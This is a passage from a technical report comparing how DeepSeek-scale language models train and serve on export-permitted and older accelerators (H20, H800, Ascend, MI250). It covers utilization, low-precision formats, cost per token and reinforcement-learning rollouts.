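| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 H20s | 226 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 668,000 H20s | 34 |

A company with money and a willing supplier could obtain 13,700 H20s. The larger run would need 668,000, about two-thirds of all the NVIDIA chips legally delivered to China in 2024.

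The difference in cost is smaller than the difference in time, because an H20 is cheaper than an H800. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per H800-hour, which puts pretraining at $5.3 million. Gao and colleagues priced an H800 at 2.85 times the price of an H20. At that ratio, the H20 run would cost $12.5 million, or 2.3 times as much. DeepSeek's figure covers only the final run and leaves out earlier experiments, which would also have been slower on H20s.

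### When utilization is not equal

The table assumes that an H20 would reach the same share of its peak as an H800. The real share could be higher because of communication. DeepSeek-V3's experts were spread across 64 chips in eight servers, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the ratio of computation to communication at about 1:1. Without countermeasures, each step would therefore have taken about twice as long. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a pipeline schedule, DualPipe, that processes some micro-batches while the data of others travels between chips. They also sent each token to at most four servers, because the network between servers carried 50 GB/s per chip, compared with 160 GB/s over NVLink. Finally, they set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processor cores to manage the traffic.

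On H20s with the same network, the arithmetic would take 6.7 times as long and the communication would take no longer. The ratio of arithmetic time to communication time would be closer to 7:1, so even poor software would spend little time waiting for the links. If the H20s reached 50% of their peak for this reason, 2,048 of them would finish in 251 days instead of 362. In an estimate for another model, IFP allowed for 40% to 90%. At 90% the run would take 139 days, still more than twice as long as on H800s, but few large runs come anywhere near 90%.

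Using more H20s to save time brings other losses. With a fixed batch and 6.7 times as many pipelines, each pipeline gets fewer micro-batches. In the earlier example, the number per pipeline falls from 60 to nine, and the idle share rises from 20% to 63%. The developer can divide the batch into smaller micro-batches, which the H20's low ridge point allows, but only until each one holds a single text sequence. After that, the developer has to split sequences between chips, which adds traffic.

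Clusters with more chips also fail more often. In ordinary synchronous training, one failed chip stops the whole run until engineers replace it and reload the last saved copy of the model. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 2,048 chips stops about every 21 hours, one of 13,700 every three hours, and one of 668,000 every four minutes. Failures that do not stop the run can be worse. Vooturi and colleagues describe processors that keep running but produce invalid numbers, which can spread through the model and into its saved copies. Their software checks every processor for such values, restarts the run automatically on spare servers, and keeps two saved copies in case a failure interrupts saving.

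Power rises less steeply than the number of chips because NVIDIA rates the H20 at 400 watts and the H800 at 700. The 13,700 H20s would draw about 5.5 megawatts, against 1.4 for DeepSeek's H800s, before cooling and other equipment. The 10²⁶ run would draw 267 megawatts on H20s and 70 on H800s, so a developer using H20s would need a much larger grid connection as well as more chips.

Software can matter as much as the choice of chip. NVIDIA reports that work on TorchTitan, a training program, made DeepSeek-V3 pretraining about six times faster on the same GB300s. Over six months, similar work on another program, JAX, brought a nearly tenfold gain on 256 chips. These gains are partly due to slow starting points, but they are about as large as the gap between an H20 and an H800, so a developer with good software on a weak chip can outperform one with bad software on a strong chip.

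The H20 has an advantage over other weak chips because it runs the same NVIDIA software as the H800, so most of DeepSeek's code would carry over. A developer who moves to Ascend or Intel chips has to rebuild or retune much of that code.

### Low-precision training

FP8 can double the speed of matrix multiplication, but it covers a much narrower range of values than BF16. Before converting a group of numbers, the software scales them so that the largest fits. If the group contains an outlier, a very large value, this scaling pushes the others so close to zero that they lose most of their precision.

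DeepSeek reduced the damage from outliers by separately scaling small groups of 128 activations or 128 × 128 weights, so that an outlier affects only its own group. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also describes a weakness in the H800, which keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it adds up the products in an FP8 matrix multiplication. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's code therefore moved the partial total to more precise circuits after every 128 products.

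DeepSeek kept the master copy of the weights in higher precision throughout, along with some parts of the model, including attention, the output layer and the component that chooses experts. It compared the method with BF16 on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, and the loss never differed by more than 0.25%.

A chip without FP8 support, such as the A100, can't use this faster arithmetic. An H800's peak speed in BF16 is 3.2 times an A100's. If the H800 trains in FP8 while the A100 stays in BF16, the ratio rises to 6.3. FP8 also removes most of the A100's lead over the H20, which reaches 296 TFLOP/s in FP8, compared with the A100's 312 in BF16.

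A real run would slow down less, because matrix multiplication takes only part of the time. NVIDIA found that it took under half the time for DeepSeek-V3. If FP8 multiplications took half the time, running them at half speed would lengthen the run by 50%, from 54 days to 81. The run would also need more memory and link capacity, since DeepSeek used FP8 to store activations and to send tokens to their experts.

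Hopper chips have the same problem with FP4, because they lack circuits for it. The table compares Rubin's peak speed with that of two Hopper chips. In the last row, the Hopper chips use FP8.

| Format on Rubin | Rubin ÷ H200 | Rubin ÷ H20 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 4 | 27 |
| FP8 | 9 | 59 |
| FP4 | 18 | 118 |

A developer restricted to H20s falls further behind each time the leading companies learn to train in a narrower number format, even if its own chips and software get no worse.

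### Training with rare communication

In ordinary data parallelism, chips exchange gradients at every step. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets several groups of chips train their own copies of the model for hundreds of steps between exchanges. The groups then average the changes to their copies, and a second optimizer uses that average to update a shared model, from which every group starts again.

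Exchanging data less often saves a lot of time. Suppose two clusters, each like DeepSeek's, train copies of DeepSeek-V3 over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. At two bytes per parameter, each cluster sends 1.34 terabytes per exchange, which takes 107 seconds. With a batch of 40 million tokens per cluster, a training step takes about 13 seconds, so an exchange at every step would leave the chips idle most of the time. An exchange every 500 steps would add less than 2% to the training time.

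Google researchers reported in 2025 that, with careful tuning, models of up to 10 billion parameters could learn as well with DiLoCo as with ordinary data parallelism. DeepSeek-V3 has 67 times as many parameters as the largest of those models.

The method helps a developer whose chips are in several places or whose clusters have slow connections between them. It does not reduce the traffic inside each copy of the model, including the exchange between experts that took up so much of DeepSeek's engineering effort. It also leaves the amount of arithmetic unchanged, so H20s would still need about 6.7 times as many chip-hours at equal utilization.

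### Large runs on weaker chips

In April 2025, IFP argued that Tencent had probably trained Hunyuan-Large on a large H20 cluster. This is the best-known claim of a large pretraining run on H20s. Tencent released the model in November 2024, with 389 billion parameters, 52 billion of them active. The claim would matter legally because a separate US rule bars the use of such chips in Chinese supercomputers. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s in one place would reach the rule's threshold, and that a smaller cluster would have needed four to nine months to perform the 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train Hunyuan-Large.

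Tencent could plausibly have pretrained Hunyuan-Large on H20s, since 10,000 of them could have finished the run in 79 days at DeepSeek's utilization. But the evidence that it did is weak. IFP relied on an outside analysis and on a mention of H20s in Tencent's published instructions for the model, which IFP acknowledged covered only fine-tuning. A copy of the instructions on Ecosyste.ms confirms this. Tencent wrote that it had tested fine-tuning on H20s and that fine-tuning the whole model required at least 32 chips. It also listed 16 "H800 or H20" chips as the requirement for running the model in BF16, so it apparently had access to H800s too and could have used those for pretraining. The claim also supported IFP's argument for halting H20 sales.

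Intel's runs on Aurora, a US government supercomputer, are much better documented. Aurora has 127,488 Intel Ponte Vecchio GPU tiles, each with 64 GB of memory. Vooturi and colleagues trained a model with 220 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, on 384 to 12,288 tiles. Each tile did about 90% as much work in the 12,288-tile run as in the 384-tile run, so 32 times as many tiles gave roughly 29 times the speed.

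That result reveals little about how efficient the tiles were to begin with, since the paper reports no MFU. The batch also grew with the number of tiles, so each tile kept the same amount of work. A developer who wants to finish a given run sooner eventually has to add tiles without enlarging the batch, which is harder to do efficiently. The 220-billion-parameter model was trained on only 100 billion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1/550 of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute. The longest runs trained models with 1.3 and 6.9 billion total parameters on 4 trillion tokens each. Both models have 1.3 billion active parameters, so each run took about 1% of DeepSeek-V3's compute.

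Less mature software also made training on Aurora less efficient. Intel's engineers found it faster to send every token to every tile in a group of experts than to send each token only where it had to go, because their communication library handled the simpler pattern much better. With custom code for the experts and the optimizer, the largest model trained 1.5 times as fast.

China Telecom's TeleChat3 is the strongest of these cases. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) describes models with 105 billion, 438 billion and 1.119 trillion parameters, trained from start to finish on Huawei Ascend chips. The largest was trained on 8,192 of them. DeepSeek reportedly failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips in 2025, so TeleChat3 is important evidence that the hardware can handle large training runs.

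The training took a lot of work, and 17 of the paper's 54 named authors are from Huawei. Some of the problems were unrelated to arithmetic speed. The Ascend chip lowers its clock speed to save power when its tasks are very short, and MoE training produces many short tasks, so chips were slowing down in the middle of training. A firmware change raised throughput by 25–30% on 4,096 chips. Keeping other programs off the processor cores that fed the training job added 10–15% in large configurations.

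The team also changed how the chips communicate, replacing a direct exchange between all of them with one that first gathered data between servers and then distributed it inside each server. With experts spread over 16 chips, throughput rose by about 15%. A pipeline schedule that overlapped computation with communication added about 10%.

Before the full run of one large model, the team also found that training on Ascend was diverging from training on another type of hardware. The initial loss was the same on both, but the results differed after the backward pass. The engineers compared intermediate values and found that the software was inconsistently applying weight decay, which gradually shrinks the parameters. Such a software error can ruin months of training even if no chip fails.

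Liu and colleagues describe MFU as high and scaling as nearly linear, but they do not report an MFU figure, how many tokens the models were trained on, or how long the runs took. TeleChat3 shows that Ascend chips can pretrain a model with more than a trillion parameters, but it is unknown how many chip-hours this takes compared with the same run on H800s.

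## Serving a trained model on older and export-permitted chips

Part of the work of serving a model depends on memory bandwidth, and an H20 has slightly more of it than an H800. How much that helps depends on the length of the prompts and replies, the number of users each chip serves at once, and the model's design.

### Prefill and decode step by step

In prefill, all the prompt's tokens pass through the model together, much as in the forward pass of training. In each layer, the attention step computes three lists of numbers for every token: the query, key and value. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier tokens, turns the results into weights, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. The chip saves the keys and values in the KV cache because later tokens will need them. The result then passes through the layer's feed-forward part, which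 in an MoE model consists of the experts. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks the first token of the reply.

Each decode pass runs only the newest token through the layers. The chip adds the token's key and value to the cache, compares its query with every cached key, and sends the result through the feed-forward part. The server then picks the next token, and the cycle repeats. A reply of 2,000 tokens takes one prefill pass and 1,999 decode passes.

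How long users wait for the first token depends mostly on prefill, and the time for each token after that depends on decode. Prefill has a high arithmetic intensity, so the H20 is slow at it. A 4,096-token prompt takes about 5.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP on Llama 3 70B, excluding attention. At full speed in FP8, eight H20s need 0.24 seconds and eight H800s need 0.04 seconds.

### How many replies a chip can decode together

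Each reply adds only one token per decode pass, so in BF16 the arithmetic intensity is roughly the number of replies in the batch. A dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, therefore reaches an H20's compute limit at about 37 replies and an H800's at about 295. Between those batch sizes, adding replies raises throughput only on the H800.

An MoE model needs a larger batch because each expert sees only some of the tokens. StepFun's *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a paper by a Chinese AI developer, gives the rule:

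batch for an MoE model = batch for a dense model ÷ share of experts in use

For each token, DeepSeek-V3 uses one expert that every token shares and eight of 256 others, or about 3.5% of the total. It has to generate about 1,050 replies at once to saturate H20s and 8,400 to saturate H800s. At 8,000 tokens of context, each reply's cache takes up 0.29 GB in an 8-bit format. The model's weights and the caches for the smaller batch fit on 11 H20s, while the weights and the caches for the larger batch need 39 H800s.

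Large batches also require chips to exchange more data. StepFun calculated the smallest share of its experts a model can use without network traffic slowing decode, with a target of 50 milliseconds per token. For a model with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, the minimum was 5.8% on H800s and 0.7% on H20s. DeepSeek-V3's share is between the two, so H800s would sit idle some of the time during network transfers, but H20s would not.

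With long contexts, KV-cache reads can far exceed weight reads, because batching does not reduce them. Qwen3-235B, an MoE model from Alibaba, has about 235 GB of weights in FP8. If 500 users share each read of the weights, each token requires reading 0.47 GB of weights. StepFun calculates that at 32,000 tokens of context, each new token also requires reading 3.15 GB of cache. The cache then accounts for 87% of the traffic, and its share grows as the reply gets longer. Memory bandwidth therefore still limits how fast such a model generates long replies, including during reinforcement learning.

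### Is the H20 20% faster than the H100?

In November 2023, Patel and colleagues wrote that the forthcoming H20 was over 20% faster than the H100 at language-model inference. IFP cited their article in April 2025 when it called for a halt to H20 sales, and repeated the figure without conditions. A month earlier, Somala's *Ban the H20* had claimed more narrowly that the H20 had 20% higher peak throughput and, at small batch sizes, 25% less delay between tokens.

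The H20 has 1.19 times the H100's memory bandwidth (4.0 against 3.35 TB/s), so bandwidth alone roughly accounts for the 20% figure. It would cut the delay between tokens by only 16%, so the claimed 25% cut needs some other explanation.

The H20 can have this lead when the batch is small, or when contexts are long and reading the cache takes most of the time. It has no such lead in prefill, where its peak arithmetic speed is 15% of the H100's, or when a large batch of short replies uses all of its arithmetic capacity.

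The H20's larger memory can increase its lead over the H100. A 70-billion-parameter model in FP8 leaves 26 GB free on an H20 and 10 GB on an H100, so one H20 has room for 2.6 times as much cache. Operators usually spread such a model over several chips, which makes the difference smaller.

In *GQLA*, Meng and Pan (2026) measured the bandwidth-bound case on an H800, which has the same memory bandwidth as an H100, and an H20-3e, a version of the H20 with 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth. They timed the attention step of one layer for 128 requests with 8,192 tokens of context each. The layer used grouped-query attention, in which several parallel attention units, or heads, share the same keys and values. The H20-3e has 43% more bandwidth than the H800 and was 35% faster.

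### DeepSeek's latent attention

DeepSeek's models reverse this result. In the original form of attention, every head has its own keys and values, so the chip uses each number it reads from the cache only once. The arithmetic intensity is about 1 FLOP per byte, and *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) cites a case where this left the GPU only 7% utilised.

DeepSeek-V3 instead uses multi-head latent attention. For each token and layer it caches one compressed list of 576 numbers, which all 128 heads share. In BF16 the list takes up 1,152 bytes. For each cached token, a head uses all 576 numbers to compare its query with the key and 512 of them again to add up the values, at 2 FLOP each time:

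intensity = 128 × 2 × (576 + 512) ÷ 1,152 ≈ 242 FLOP per byte

This ratio of operations to bytes is slightly below the H800's ridge point of 295 but 6.5 times the H20's. Operations and bytes grow in proportion, so the ratio stays the same for any batch size or context length. When this attention runs on a single H20, compute speed is always the limit.

Meng and Pan measured both types of attention, again with 128 requests and 8,192 tokens of context:

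| Attention | Intensity (FLOP per byte) | H800 (tokens/s, one layer) | H20-3e (tokens/s, one layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query, 16 heads per group | 16 | 74,700 | 100,600 |
| Latent | 242 | 261,300 | 47,400 |

Latent attention makes the H800 3.5 times as fast because it reads far less data, but it also requires more arithmetic, which makes the H20-3e less than half as fast. According to StepFun, attention in DeepSeek-V3 takes 147 billion FLOP per token at 8,000 tokens of context, about twice as much as the rest of the model.

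Somala argued that long contexts stay memory-bound even with latent attention, so older chips are at less of a disadvantage on them. Long contexts do stay memory-bound on an H100, but not on an H20 or an A100, whose ridge points are 37 and 153. Attention takes up a larger share of the work as the context grows, so performance on those two chips depends even more on arithmetic speed.

Splitting the heads across eight chips leaves each with 16, but each chip still reads the whole shared cache, so its arithmetic intensity falls to about 30. An H20 should suit this workload well, but Dege, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *FlashMLA-ETAP* that existing software often used less than 25% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. The matrix instruction on Hopper chips works on blocks of at least 64 rows, and the software gave each head one row, so with 16 heads, 48 of the 64 rows held only padding.

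They swapped the two sides of the multiplication so that the thousands of cached tokens filled the rows. At 64,000 tokens of context, this raised the speed of attention from 32 to 89 TFLOP/s. The effect on a whole model is smaller. At 16,000 tokens, attention took about 30% of a decode pass and its speed rose from 27 to 61 TFLOP/s, which would make the entire pass about 20% faster.

Meng and Pan's measurements support this explanation. The H20-3e's speed doubled when they reduced the number of heads per chip from 128 to 64, and then stayed the same at 32 and 16.

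Developers can also adapt the model to the chip. Meng and Pan converted DeepSeek-V3.1 so that it could run with either latent or grouped-query attention. On eight H20-3e chips, the grouped-query version produced 22–35% more output at the same batch size. The conversion barely changed the model's average score on eight benchmarks (from 77.84% to 77.79%), but it made the model worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity from 3.21 to 6.05.

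### DeepSeek-R1 on H20 servers

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, runs very large clusters of H20s. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's engineers serve DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3. The engineers use eight H20s for each copy of the model that does prefill and sixteen for each copy that does decode. With 4,096-token prompts, an eight-chip server processed 16,500 input tokens per second or generated 5,700 output tokens per second.

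Ant offers three levels of service, which differ in the maximum time per token:

| Time per token | Requests per chip | Output per chip (tokens/s) | Output per user (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 ms | 48 | 714 | 15 |
| Under 50 ms | 32 | 675 | 21 |
| Under 30 ms | 12 | 423 | 35 |

Going from 32 to 48 requests per chip serves 50% more users but raises output by only 6%, which suggests that the chips are close to saturation. The roofline model predicts saturation at about the same point, when each expert on an H20 receives 37 tokens per pass. Sixteen chips with 48 requests each have 768 in progress. The server also drafts an extra token for each request and checks it in the same pass, so an average expert receives 48 tokens per pass.

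If the chip has spare computing capacity, checking more drafted tokens adds little time, and each correct one saves a pass through the model. In Ant's tests with one request per chip, longer drafts raised output from 43 to 52 tokens a second. With 32 requests per chip, they reduced it from 675 to 554, because the chip had no spare capacity for checking drafted tokens that turned out to be wrong.

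LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) gives results for H100s running the same serving software, SGLang. With 2,000-token prompts, a server of eight H100s processed 52,300 input tokens or generated 22,300 output tokens per second. That is 3.2 times the H20 server's prefill speed and 3.9 times its decode speed. Longer prompts slowed the H20s, but the result is still far from a 20% lead.

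The prefill gap is less than half the 6.7-fold gap that the specifications imply, because the H20s used a larger share of their peak compute. Based on only the 37 billion active parameters, the H20s reached 52% of their FP8 peak, while the H100s reached 24%.

An operator can also use different chips for the two phases. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) describes a system in which 32 H200s handled prefill for long prompts and 64 H20s did everything else. Its throughput was 54% higher than that of 96 H20s, or about 15% higher at equal cost. Sending all prefill to the H200s worked less well because the two groups then finished work at very different rates. A company with mostly H20s could therefore benefit most from a few H200s by using them for prefill on long prompts.

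### DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the AMD MI250

AMD's MI250 is closely related to the MI250X. Huang (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a*, ran a recent MoE model on four MI250 boards, which together have eight processors with 64 GB of memory each. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters, about 13 billion of them active. It stores its experts in FP4 and most of its other weights in FP8. The model fits because of these narrow formats, since in BF16 its weights would take up 568 GB, more than the boards' 512 GB.

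With a single request, the boards generated 88.6 tokens a second. With 64 requests, they generated 1,327 tokens a second, or about 21 per request. That total falls to 830 when it includes prefill and the periods when some requests had already finished. Prefill ran at about 10,400 tokens a second for 8,000-token prompts.

A single user would find 88.6 tokens a second comfortable, but the memory bandwidth would allow far more. If each board reads 3.2 TB/s, like an MI250X, the four together could read 13 billion one-byte parameters nearly 1,000 times a second. Huang attributes the shortfall partly to small matrices, sorting tokens by expert, and synchronising the processors after each layer. Earlier, when the model ran on two boards, a faster way of combining the processors' results raised the speed from about 26 to 60 tokens a second.

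Unpacking FP4 also takes time. The MI250 has circuits for 16-bit numbers and 8-bit integers but not for FP4, so it has to convert each weight before using it. During decode, Huang's software converts the weights to small integers as they arrive from memory, multiplies them by activations rounded to 8 bits, and then applies the scale factors. Converting the weights in advance would avoid this step, but the chip would have to read twice as many bytes. When Huang tried converting them in advance, one part of the expert calculation slowed from 7.2 to 10.5 milliseconds.

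In prefill, software can unpack a weight once and use it for many tokens. Early software did not do this and took 12.9 seconds to produce the first token for a 1,028-token prompt. After many changes, a prompt more than four times as long took under two seconds.

Correctness was a bigger problem than speed. An early version ran at about 60 tokens a second, but one stage of the expert calculation was producing only zeros. Huang fixed that, but the next stage was still reading its weights in the wrong order. With both errors fixed, the model generated only about 15 tokens a second, which was the starting point for the later speed gains.

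Other bugs were harder to notice. The software misread some of the scale factors, and tests that used the same value for every scale factor could not detect the error. Seven of the eight processors were also using attention values meant for the first.

An earlier method that drafted several tokens at a time seemed to reach about 1,500 tokens a second, but it skipped most of the experts when checking the drafts. One of Huang's routine checks was to ask the model for the capital of France, which a model can answer correctly even with such a fault. Huang did not benchmark the final version's answer quality or fill its million-token cache, so it is unclear how well the system would handle long documents.

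### What a token costs

A chip that can run a model may still be too expensive to compete. StepFun estimated the cost of decoding on four chips, assuming that each always runs at its peak. Costs are in dollars per million output tokens, at 8,000 tokens of context. The A800 in the table is a version of the A100 that NVIDIA sold in China, with slower links between chips.

| Chip | Price per hour | DeepSeek-V3 (latent) | Qwen3-235B (grouped-query) | Step-3 (StepFun's design) |
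|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | $2.00 | 0.068 | 0.143 | 0.063 |
| H20 | $0.80 | 0.164 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| A800 | $0.75 | 0.146 | 0.110 | 0.076 |
| Ascend 910B | $0.67 | 0.145 | 0.120 | 0.078 |

The H20 is the cheapest chip for Qwen3 and the most expensive for DeepSeek-V3. StepFun gave Step-3's attention an arithmetic intensity between those of the other two models, so its cost varies much less between chips. Real costs are higher than these. At $0.80 an hour, Ant's best rate of 714 tokens a second comes to $0.31 per million tokens for decode alone.

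Older chips have remained fairly competitive on dense models. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) compared the V100, A100 and H100 on Llama 3 70B and found that each generation raised speed by only about 25% at a fixed cost per token. *The 1/W Law* (2026) projects a larger gain within the Hopper generation. At 8,000 tokens of context, an H200 would serve a similar model with 2.1 times as many tokens per watt as an H100, at about a 50% higher rental price.

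The gap is much wider for large MoE models on current rack-scale systems, which connect 72 chips through NVLink. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares the H100 with one such system, the GB200 NVL72, at three speeds per user. It prices an H100 at $1.17 an hour and a GB200 at $1.86, based on July 2026 prices for a large cloud company that owns its chips.

| Speed per user | GB200 NVL72 ($ per million tokens) | H100 ($ per million tokens) | Ratio |
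|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.082 | 0.59 | 7 |
| Middle | 0.091 | 1.45 | 16 |
| Highest | 0.11 | 2.18 | 20 |

NVIDIA advertises a larger advantage, saying that its GB300 racks cut the cost per token for fast responses by up to 35 times compared with Hopper (Bacudo, 2026, *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs*).

Part of the GB200's lead over the H100 comes from lower-precision number formats. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025), each GB200 generated 9,087 tokens a second with BF16 attention and FP8 experts, and 13,386 with FP8 attention and FP4 experts. Even the lower rate is 3.3 times that of an H100 in the 96-chip test, although a GB200 has only about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth.

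The links between chips probably account for some of the rest. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* compares GB300 racks with B300s, chips of the same generation that NVIDIA sells in smaller servers. The racks cost a quarter as much per token as the B300s at the lowest speed per user, but 48% more at the highest.

These results contradict Somala's estimate that a chip one generation old might deliver 60–70% of current inference performance. For DeepSeek-R1, an H100 delivers 3–9% of a GB200's output at the speeds SemiAnalysis tested. An H20 is further behind. At Ant's best rate, an H20 would have to cost about $0.10 an hour, an eighth of the price StepFun assumed, to match the GB200's decode cost in the LMSYS test. Ant's longer prompts explain part of this gap, but not most of it.

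A company that already owns H100s can leave the purchase price out of the comparison, because it has already spent that money. Suppose an H100 and its cooling draw 1.3 kilowatts, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity then costs about $0.10 an hour, or 9% of the full cost of ownership. At the lowest speed in the table, generating a million tokens would use $0.05 of electricity, less than the $0.082 they cost on a new GB200. At the two higher speeds, the H100's electricity alone costs more than the GB200's total. Old H100s are therefore worth keeping for slow, high-volume work, unless the data centre is short of power and could use it for newer chips.

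Little public evidence shows how busy older accelerators are. Somala reported in 2025 that many Chinese companies bought GPUs in the 2023 rush to build language models, then left them underused when they gave up on building the models. An Alibaba Cloud researcher described many supposed 10,000-GPU clusters as separate groups of chips in different places. Such clusters are poor for pretraining, but serving needs only enough linked chips to hold one copy of the model. In FP8, DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 671 GB, so it fits on one server of eight H20s but needs two servers with eight A100s each.

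## Reinforcement learning for reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and developers teach it to do this well mainly through reinforcement learning. Each training round combines the two workloads described so far. The model generates answers, much as it would for users, and then chips update its parameters, much as in pretraining. A developer can run these on different chips, so H20s that would be slow at pretraining may still be able to do a large part of the work.

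### One round of the loop

A training round starts with rollouts, in which chips holding the current model generate several answers to each prompt in a batch, such as a maths problem or a software bug. They spend most of this time on decode, which memory bandwidth usually limits. Fast links matter only among the few chips that share one copy of the model, because separate copies work on different prompts and don't exchange data.

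In tasks that take many turns, the model runs a command or clicks a link, a program called the environment returns the result, and the model continues from there. Environments run mostly on CPUs. Each result adds text that the accelerators must process, so these rollouts involve much more prefill than single-turn ones.

The next step is to score the model's outputs. A program can check a maths answer or run tests on code without an accelerator. Other tasks need a second model as a judge, which can leave much of its hardware idle. Gao and colleagues reserved four H800s for a judge with 7 billion parameters, which used 7.4% of their capacity on average. In another test, they moved scoring to a service that several jobs shared and used the freed chips for rollouts, which cut the average rollout time from 158 seconds to 77.

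The update then turns scores into new parameters. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the answers to each prompt with one another:

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model generates eight answers, and the two correct ones score 1 while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, although they took just as long to generate.

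Updating the model takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as generating text, but it usually takes less time because the chips can process thousands of tokens together, as in pretraining. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *RLBoost* that generating rollouts took up to 73% of each round when both stages ran on the same H100s.

The update also needs more memory than rollouts. At two bytes per parameter, a 14-billion-parameter model takes up 28 GB during rollouts and fits on one H20 or H800. At 16 bytes per parameter, training it takes 224 GB, which requires at least three chips of either type. Those chips must exchange gradients, so they need fast links to one another. At the end of the round, they send the new weights to the rollout chips.

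### Synchronous and asynchronous training

In synchronous training, each stage waits for the previous one to finish. The newest version of the model generates every answer, which keeps learning stable, but if rollouts and updates run on separate chips, one group is always idle. *WEAVE* (Wu, Cao and colleagues) describes one type of job in which rollouts took about six times as long as updates, so the expensive update chips would sit idle for about six-sevenths of each round.

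This idle time can cost more than the cheaper chips save. Wu, Cao and colleagues replayed 200 jobs from two weeks on a production cluster, using models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Running every job on H800s alone cost about $710 an hour. Giving each job its own H20s for rollouts and H800s for updates cost about $940. Their scheduler, WEAVE, cut this to $510 by running one job's rollouts while another job used the H800s for its update.

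WEAVE needs several jobs of suitable sizes to fill the gaps, so it would not help a developer using all its chips for one large run. It also has to keep every job's weights and training data in the servers' main memory, because a cold start took up to 135 seconds.

Asynchronous training removes most of the waiting from a single job. The rollout chips keep generating while the update chips work on finished answers. Some of those answers come from an older version of the model, and the developer sets a staleness limit on how old they can be. With a limit of 1, a model at version 20 can learn from answers that version 19 or 20 began, and the software discards anything older.

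The limit matters because the update assumes that the current model would have produced these answers with about the same probability. The more the versions differ, the less informative the scores are about the current model's choices. Gao and colleagues found that raising the limit from 1 to as much as 6 shortened each round by at most 18%. In their test of a 32-billion-parameter model, a limit of 2 gave faster progress early on, but the model took slightly longer to reach the target score than with a limit of 1.

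A staleness limit lets the two groups of chips work at the same time, but it can't make up for a lasting difference in speed. If rollouts are too slow, the update chips run out of answers to train on. If updates are too slow, finished answers pile up until they reach the limit and the rollout chips have to stop. The developer has to size the two groups so that they process tokens at the same average rate.

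Updating the weights also adds prefill work, which is slow on H20s. The cached keys and values for an unfinished answer were computed with the old weights, so Gao and colleagues' software recomputes them after each update before continuing the answer. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 32,000 tokens of history, this requires about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, excluding attention. At peak BF16 throughput, that takes 3.5 seconds on an H20 and 0.5 seconds on an H800. An H20 with 16 such answers in progress would need nearly a minute for this after every update.

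### H20s for rollouts, H800s for updates

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well this division of work suits the two chips in *AREAL-HEX*. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters asynchronously on maths problems and compared three clusters that cost about the same to rent: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and 24 of each. They assumed hourly prices of $5.28 for an H800 and $1.85 for an H20.

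Per dollar, the H20 was 2.72 times better than the H800 at rollouts, and the H800 was 3.12 times better than the H20 at updates. The next table compares these results with ratios predicted from the chips' specifications, assuming that only memory bandwidth limits rollouts and only arithmetic speed limits updates. The table gives two predictions because Yan and colleagues list lower specifications for the H800 (756 TFLOP/s and 2 TB/s) than Gao and colleagues do (989.5 TFLOP/s and 3.35 TB/s).

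| Advantage per dollar | Predicted, Gao's figures | Predicted, Yan's figures | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 at rollouts | 3.4 | 5.7 | 2.72 |
| H800 at updates | 2.3 | 1.8 | 3.12 |

The H20 did worse in both stages than either set of specifications predicts. Per chip, an H20 generated about 95% as many tokens as an H800, although its higher bandwidth should have let it generate at least 19% more. For updates, one H800 did the work of 8.9 H20s, rather than the 6.7 that Gao and colleagues' figures imply. Yan and colleagues attribute part of this to the difficulty of spreading an update across many H20s. They found that five H20s could not match one H800 in training, although by their figures the five had about the same combined arithmetic speed.

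The H20's advantage in rollouts therefore comes almost entirely from its price. On these measurements, rollouts cost less on an H20 as long as its price is below about 95% of an H800's. Updates cost less on an H800 unless its price is at least nearly nine times an H20's.

Yan and colleagues' costs per token also show how much a developer gains from using both chips. The table gives the cost of a job that generates tokens and then trains on the same number, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with the cheapest combination set to 100.

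| Chips | Rollouts | Updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800s for both | 150 | 45 | 195 |
| H20s for both | 55 | 139 | 194 |
| H20s for rollouts, H800s for updates | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Using only H20s or only H800s costs nearly twice as much as combining them. Results are similar for the larger models, with totals between 190 and 201 for a single type of chip. A developer with only H20s seems no worse off than one with only H800s.

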